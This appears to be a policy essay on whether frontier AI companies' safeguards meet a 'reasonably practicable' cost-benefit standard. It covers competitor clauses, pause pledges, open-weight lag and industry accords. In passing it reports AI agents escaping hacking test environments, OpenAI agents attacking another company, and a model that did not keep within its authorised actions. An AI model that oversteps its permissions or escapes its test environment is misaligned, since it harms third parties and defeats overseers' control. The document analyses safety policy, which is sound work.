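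Averaging everyone's estimates wouldn't settle the harder cases. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns that averages mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If someone gives equal weight to yearly probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a million, the average is about one in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from the higher figure. The average is still the right number to use in the inequality, but the result then depends on how much weight the most worried forecasters deserve.

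Companies could make these disputes easier to resolve by publishing their own assumptions. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that sound risk management requires putting a number on uncertainty, even a guess. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would stop. Narayanan and Kapoor would worry that a guess looks more precise than it is. But a company that rejects a $100 million safeguard has implicitly judged the benefit too small, and outsiders could challenge that judgment more easily if they knew the company's assumptions.

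Some measures are worthwhile even if catastrophes are extremely unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such "no regret" policies, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Several would address weaknesses that reviewers found in the companies. Uncertainty is also a weak reason to forgo precautions that recover part of their cost, such as securing model weights and monitoring hacking tests.

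### Harm without an upper limit

If the harm is infinite, the break-even reduction is zero, so a $5 million risk office and a permanent end to AI research would pass the test equally well. The test would also approve opposite policies, because keeping a model's weights secret might prevent extinction by stopping an attacker, and publishing them might prevent it by helping defenders. If a single measure might either prevent or cause extinction, the calculation becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

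Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. A finite harm raises the same problem if it is large enough. Some people count the loss of everyone who might ever be born as part of the harm of extinction, and against a harm that large, almost every precaution would count as reasonably practicable. The standard would then have no more of a limit than a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible".

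Collman and colleagues are right that AI differs from building a bridge, where even a total failure won't kill a billion people. But an unknown upper limit doesn't mean the harm is unlimited. A critic can judge safety measures against a figure that developers already accept, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If a measure is worth its cost to guard against $100 billion of damage, it is still worth it if it might also prevent something worse.

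A limit on H makes the test too lenient towards companies. It leaves out most of what makes extinction worse than other disasters, so the test could reject an expensive measure that a full accounting would require. The test can therefore prove a shortfall, but passing it doesn't show that a company has done enough.

### A safeguard's effect may be just as uncertain

Limiting H doesn't help with Δp, the reduction in risk that a measure achieves. Δp is the risk multiplied by the share of it that the measure removes. Tests can give some idea of that share, but an attacker who fails against one company's model may get the same help from another.

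Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safeguards inside a model are inherently limited because the model often has no information about how someone will use its answer. A persuasive email, for example, might be for marketing or for fraud. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as the filters that scan incoming email. This argument is strong for emails and ordinary programming, but weaker for detailed instructions for making a weapon, which have few innocent uses.

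Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate shows how much this uncertainty can matter. Suppose that, without AI, novices would have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion biological catastrophe (an invented figure), and that AI multiplies this chance by as much as it multiplied success on a typical task in the trial. At the central estimate of 1.42, a filter that removed all the uplift would be worth $42 million a year. At the top of the interval, it would be worth $162 million. At the bottom, AI would be making novices less successful, and the filter would do more harm than good. People who agreed on the harm and on the probability without AI could therefore still disagree about whether a filter that costs $50 million a year is worth it.

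Companies are partly responsible for how little anyone knows about uplift. Hong and colleagues showed in a trial that it can be measured, yet the AI Safety Index's reviewers found that no company had run such a trial on its flagship model. Companies have a reasonable excuse for not testing every model this way, because the trial took eight weeks and its results came out about six months later, when the models it tested were no longer the newest. A trial of one task would cover less but could finish sooner. Cell culture, one of the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, showed the clearest difference between the groups.

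## Can one company be expected to do what its rivals will not?

The frontier developers' main defence is that a safeguard one company adopts alone may cost it a great deal and do little to protect the public. A person blocked by one company's filter against biological misuse can open an account with another company. Mine safety is different, because an owner who props up a tunnel protects the miners in it whatever other owners do.

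Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them. The companies with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

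Reasonable practicability limits this argument. A company loses business when a customer leaves for a rival, but HSE's list of costs doesn't include falling behind. An attacker's move to a rival does count, because HSE subtracts any risk that a measure transfers to other people. Competition therefore matters mainly through Δp, the reduction in risk, and a company has to show that the danger would move elsewhere along with the business.

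### How the pledges to pause changed

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise always had an exception, which GovAI traced through the policy's early versions.

| Version | When Anthropic promised to hold back | Exception or addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it lacked the safeguards to keep risk acceptable | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
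| 2.0 (October 2024) | As before | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk | No promise to delay in other cases |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0 | It "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

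The two remaining promises to delay apply only to models that could dramatically speed up AI research. They don't cover the case Anthropic's argument is about, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive to adopt, but says it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3, wrote in a personal post that the policy had always warned that key commitments might change if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic of Anthropic objected that the old text had presented the policy as unconditional. GovAI's analysts think both have a point, because the exception was there but many people believed the pledge was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

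OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a promise to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a comparison with the previous version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to such capabilities. The framework also has a competitor clause, which drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own, on three conditions:

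- Lowering them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

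Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI warn that safety standards can fall across the industry when companies measure risk against their competitors. OpenAI's conditions slow this down but don't prevent it. Suppose the least careful of five companies releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards. Each of the other four could argue that attackers already have what they need, so weakening its own safeguards would add little risk. All four could then lower their safeguards to just above the worst company's level. If that company later improved, such a clause would not require the others to restore the safeguards they had removed.

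Google DeepMind had given itself similar leeway in its security recommendations. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as companies that had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

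That describes the promises fairly, at least for Anthropic, whose conditions for pausing have plainly narrowed. The change is weaker evidence that the companies abandoned something practicable. GovAI's analysts already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and a pledge that few expect a company to keep is little evidence of what the company could practicably do. The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive measures or a pause.

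### Two firms and one filter

An example with invented figures shows when the competition objection holds. Two equally capable companies, A and B, sell models that a terrorist could misuse. Each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe. A filter costs $60 million a year and stops every attacker who tries the model it protects. If only one company has a filter, four in five of the attackers it stops switch to the other company's model.

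| Who installs the filter | Yearly probability of catastrophe | Value of the reduction | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 0.20% | – | – |
| One company | 0.18% | $20 million | $60 million |
| Both companies | 0% | $200 million | $120 million |

Acting alone, A would spend $60 million for a benefit worth $20 million. With the disproportion factor D at 1, A may leave the filter out, and so may B. Together, they would spend $120 million for a benefit worth $200 million, so if both leave it out, the industry falls short of what is reasonably practicable even though neither company does.

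But the excuse fails if D is 3 or more, because each company would then have to install the filter even if the other refused. B also loses the excuse once A has installed the filter. B's model then attracts most of A's attackers as well as its own, so B's filter would remove 0.18 percentage points of risk, worth $180 million, for the same $60 million. B might still refuse because most of the harm would fall on other people, but that doesn't excuse it, because H includes that harm.

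By the time of FAR.AI's comparison in July 2026, Google DeepMind and xAI, like B, had rivals that were already using stronger defences. They could therefore hardly argue that better filters of their own would achieve little because nobody else had them.

Anthropic's argument about pausing goes further than the example. Anthropic claims that a pause might increase the total risk, in which case Δp would be negative and no value of D could require the pause. This could be true if the company that pauses does unusually valuable safety work or if its rivals are unusually reckless. But every leading developer can claim to be the responsible one, and none is a neutral judge of how much the world would lose if it fell behind.

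Acting together can also make a measure less demanding. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, companies would have to protect their weights only against attackers outside a credible safety regime, so its members wouldn't need to guard against one another.

### Safeguards that don't depend on rivals

Many of the shortfalls described earlier have little to do with competition. When a company's agents escape from a hacking test, the damage doesn't depend on how other companies run their tests. A company that seals its test environment and monitors its agents therefore gets nearly all of the benefit even if no other company does the same. This is also true of fixing a misconfigured publishing system or listening to employees who report a problem.

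GovAI's analysts suggest further steps that Anthropic could have promised unconditionally without much sacrifice. It could guarantee a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Neither step would noticeably help a competitor.

A company that can't sustain a safety measure alone can still make joint action more likely. It can publish evidence of its own safeguards, promise to match its rivals' safeguards, and support rules that would bind everyone. GovAI's analysts argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026, though they acknowledge that the political climate made this difficult. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions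 on legislation. A company that resists rules that would bind its competitors has a much weaker claim that their conduct leaves it no choice.

### When free models are four months behind

Open-weight models are a harder problem, because no later agreement can add filters to copies already downloaded. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Someone blocked by a closed model's filters may therefore need to wait only a few months for an open-weight model with similar capabilities.

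In the two-firm example, suppose a free, open-weight model were as capable as those of A and B, and four in five of the attackers stopped by either company moved to it. Even if both companies installed the filter, the benefit would fall from $200 million a year to $40 million, well below the $120 million cost. So if an open-weight model caught up completely, even joint action might not be worth its cost.

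A lag of four months restores part of the benefit. When a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, attackers have nowhere else to get it, so the two filters are worth the full $200 million a year. After four months their value drops to $40 million a year. The average over the whole period depends on T, the number of months that defenders need to deal with the new danger:

average yearly benefit = (4 × $200 million + (T − 4) × $40 million) ÷ T

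The formula applies when T is at least 4. If defenders need six months, the average is about $147 million and the filters are worth their cost. At eight months, the average equals the cost. If defenders need a year, the average is $93 million, so the filters are not worth their cost when D is 1. When D is 2, they are worth it for any period up to 32 months.

The time defenders need probably varies widely. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, at a cost that could be under $50 per run. Software companies can repair many such flaws within four months if they hear about them first. Preparing for a new biological weapon could take far longer, because it may require vaccines, stocks of equipment and better screening of orders. Four months would then be a small part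 of the time needed, so blocking misuse of closed models would achieve less.

The four-month figure describes general capability, but the gap in a particular field, such as virology, could be wider or narrower. An open-weight developer could also leave dangerous material out of its training data, though an attacker might be able to add it back.

The lag before free models catch up adds less to the value of securing model weights than it might seem, because a thief who took a released model's weights would get only what will be freely available some months later. But a company's unreleased models are further ahead, and a thief who published stolen weights would give everyone else the same head start. Free models don't reduce the benefit of keeping a company's own agents under control, because those agents could still break into someone else's servers.

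### Delay is always available

A developer can often argue that nobody knew how to build a better safeguard, but it can't say the same about delaying a release or training run. Critics can therefore always propose delay as an alternative, and have to show only that its benefits would have outweighed the drawbacks.

A delay does little to reduce risk unless staff use the time to finish tests, repair weaknesses or warn the people who would have to defend against a new ability. OpenAI could have paused for a week in early July to investigate a known escape, which would have had an obvious purpose and limited downsides. Halting until someone works out how to control superhuman systems would have much larger downsides and no certain end.

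One company can bear some delay, as OpenAI did in 2026. Its training pauses lasted two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September. In August, Free Press Journal reported that many of its research tasks related to Astra or cybersecurity would stay on hold until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said the wait would last "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

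OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Gray Swan has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one version doesn't seem to have stopped OpenAI from competing.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The two training pauses together lasted 25 days, about a fifth of the four-month lead over open-weight models. OpenAI probably lost less of its lead than that, because each pause covered only part of its work. But its closest rivals may be only weeks behind, so the same delay could matter more against them.

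These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can wait for weeks when it has a specific problem to fix, but not that it could wait for a year. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to stop, because its agents had attacked another company. And it wasn't entirely alone, since Anthropic suspended some training that summer.

A company loses less ground by delaying a model if its government makes its rivals delay too. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. Such rules don't bind developers in other countries, however.

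### What the companies have agreed

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute found these statements heavily conditional. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms others could verify, and no company committed to going first. The proposals also did not settle what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

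Conditional promises can all be sincere and still lead to no action. If A and B each promise to install the filter once the other does, both may wait forever. Each needs evidence of what the other is doing, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors requires "strong evidence" about all of them. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of that evidence.

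On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The most useful part of the accord is its auditors, who could assure each company that the others are keeping their word. A company could adopt most of the other measures alone, because measures such as a board committee cost little and don't send customers to a rival. The accord does much less for expensive measures such as long delays or SL4 security, where companies most need to act together. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer has signed it, so it doesn't cover several of the companies that release open-weight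 models.

Agreement on anything stricter has been slow. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Sam Altman had taken employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be difficult. On 30 November, two months after signing the accord, OpenAI wrote that it was increasingly making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which suggests that the accord hadn't yet given companies much assurance about one another.

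OpenAI proposes that companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The thresholds would be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first test would mainly check whether people can still monitor the model. Perplexity could help companies agree on when a safeguard is due, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguard works. Although OpenAI considers its own perplexity figures commercially sensitive, it has decided to publish them over time without waiting for its rivals.
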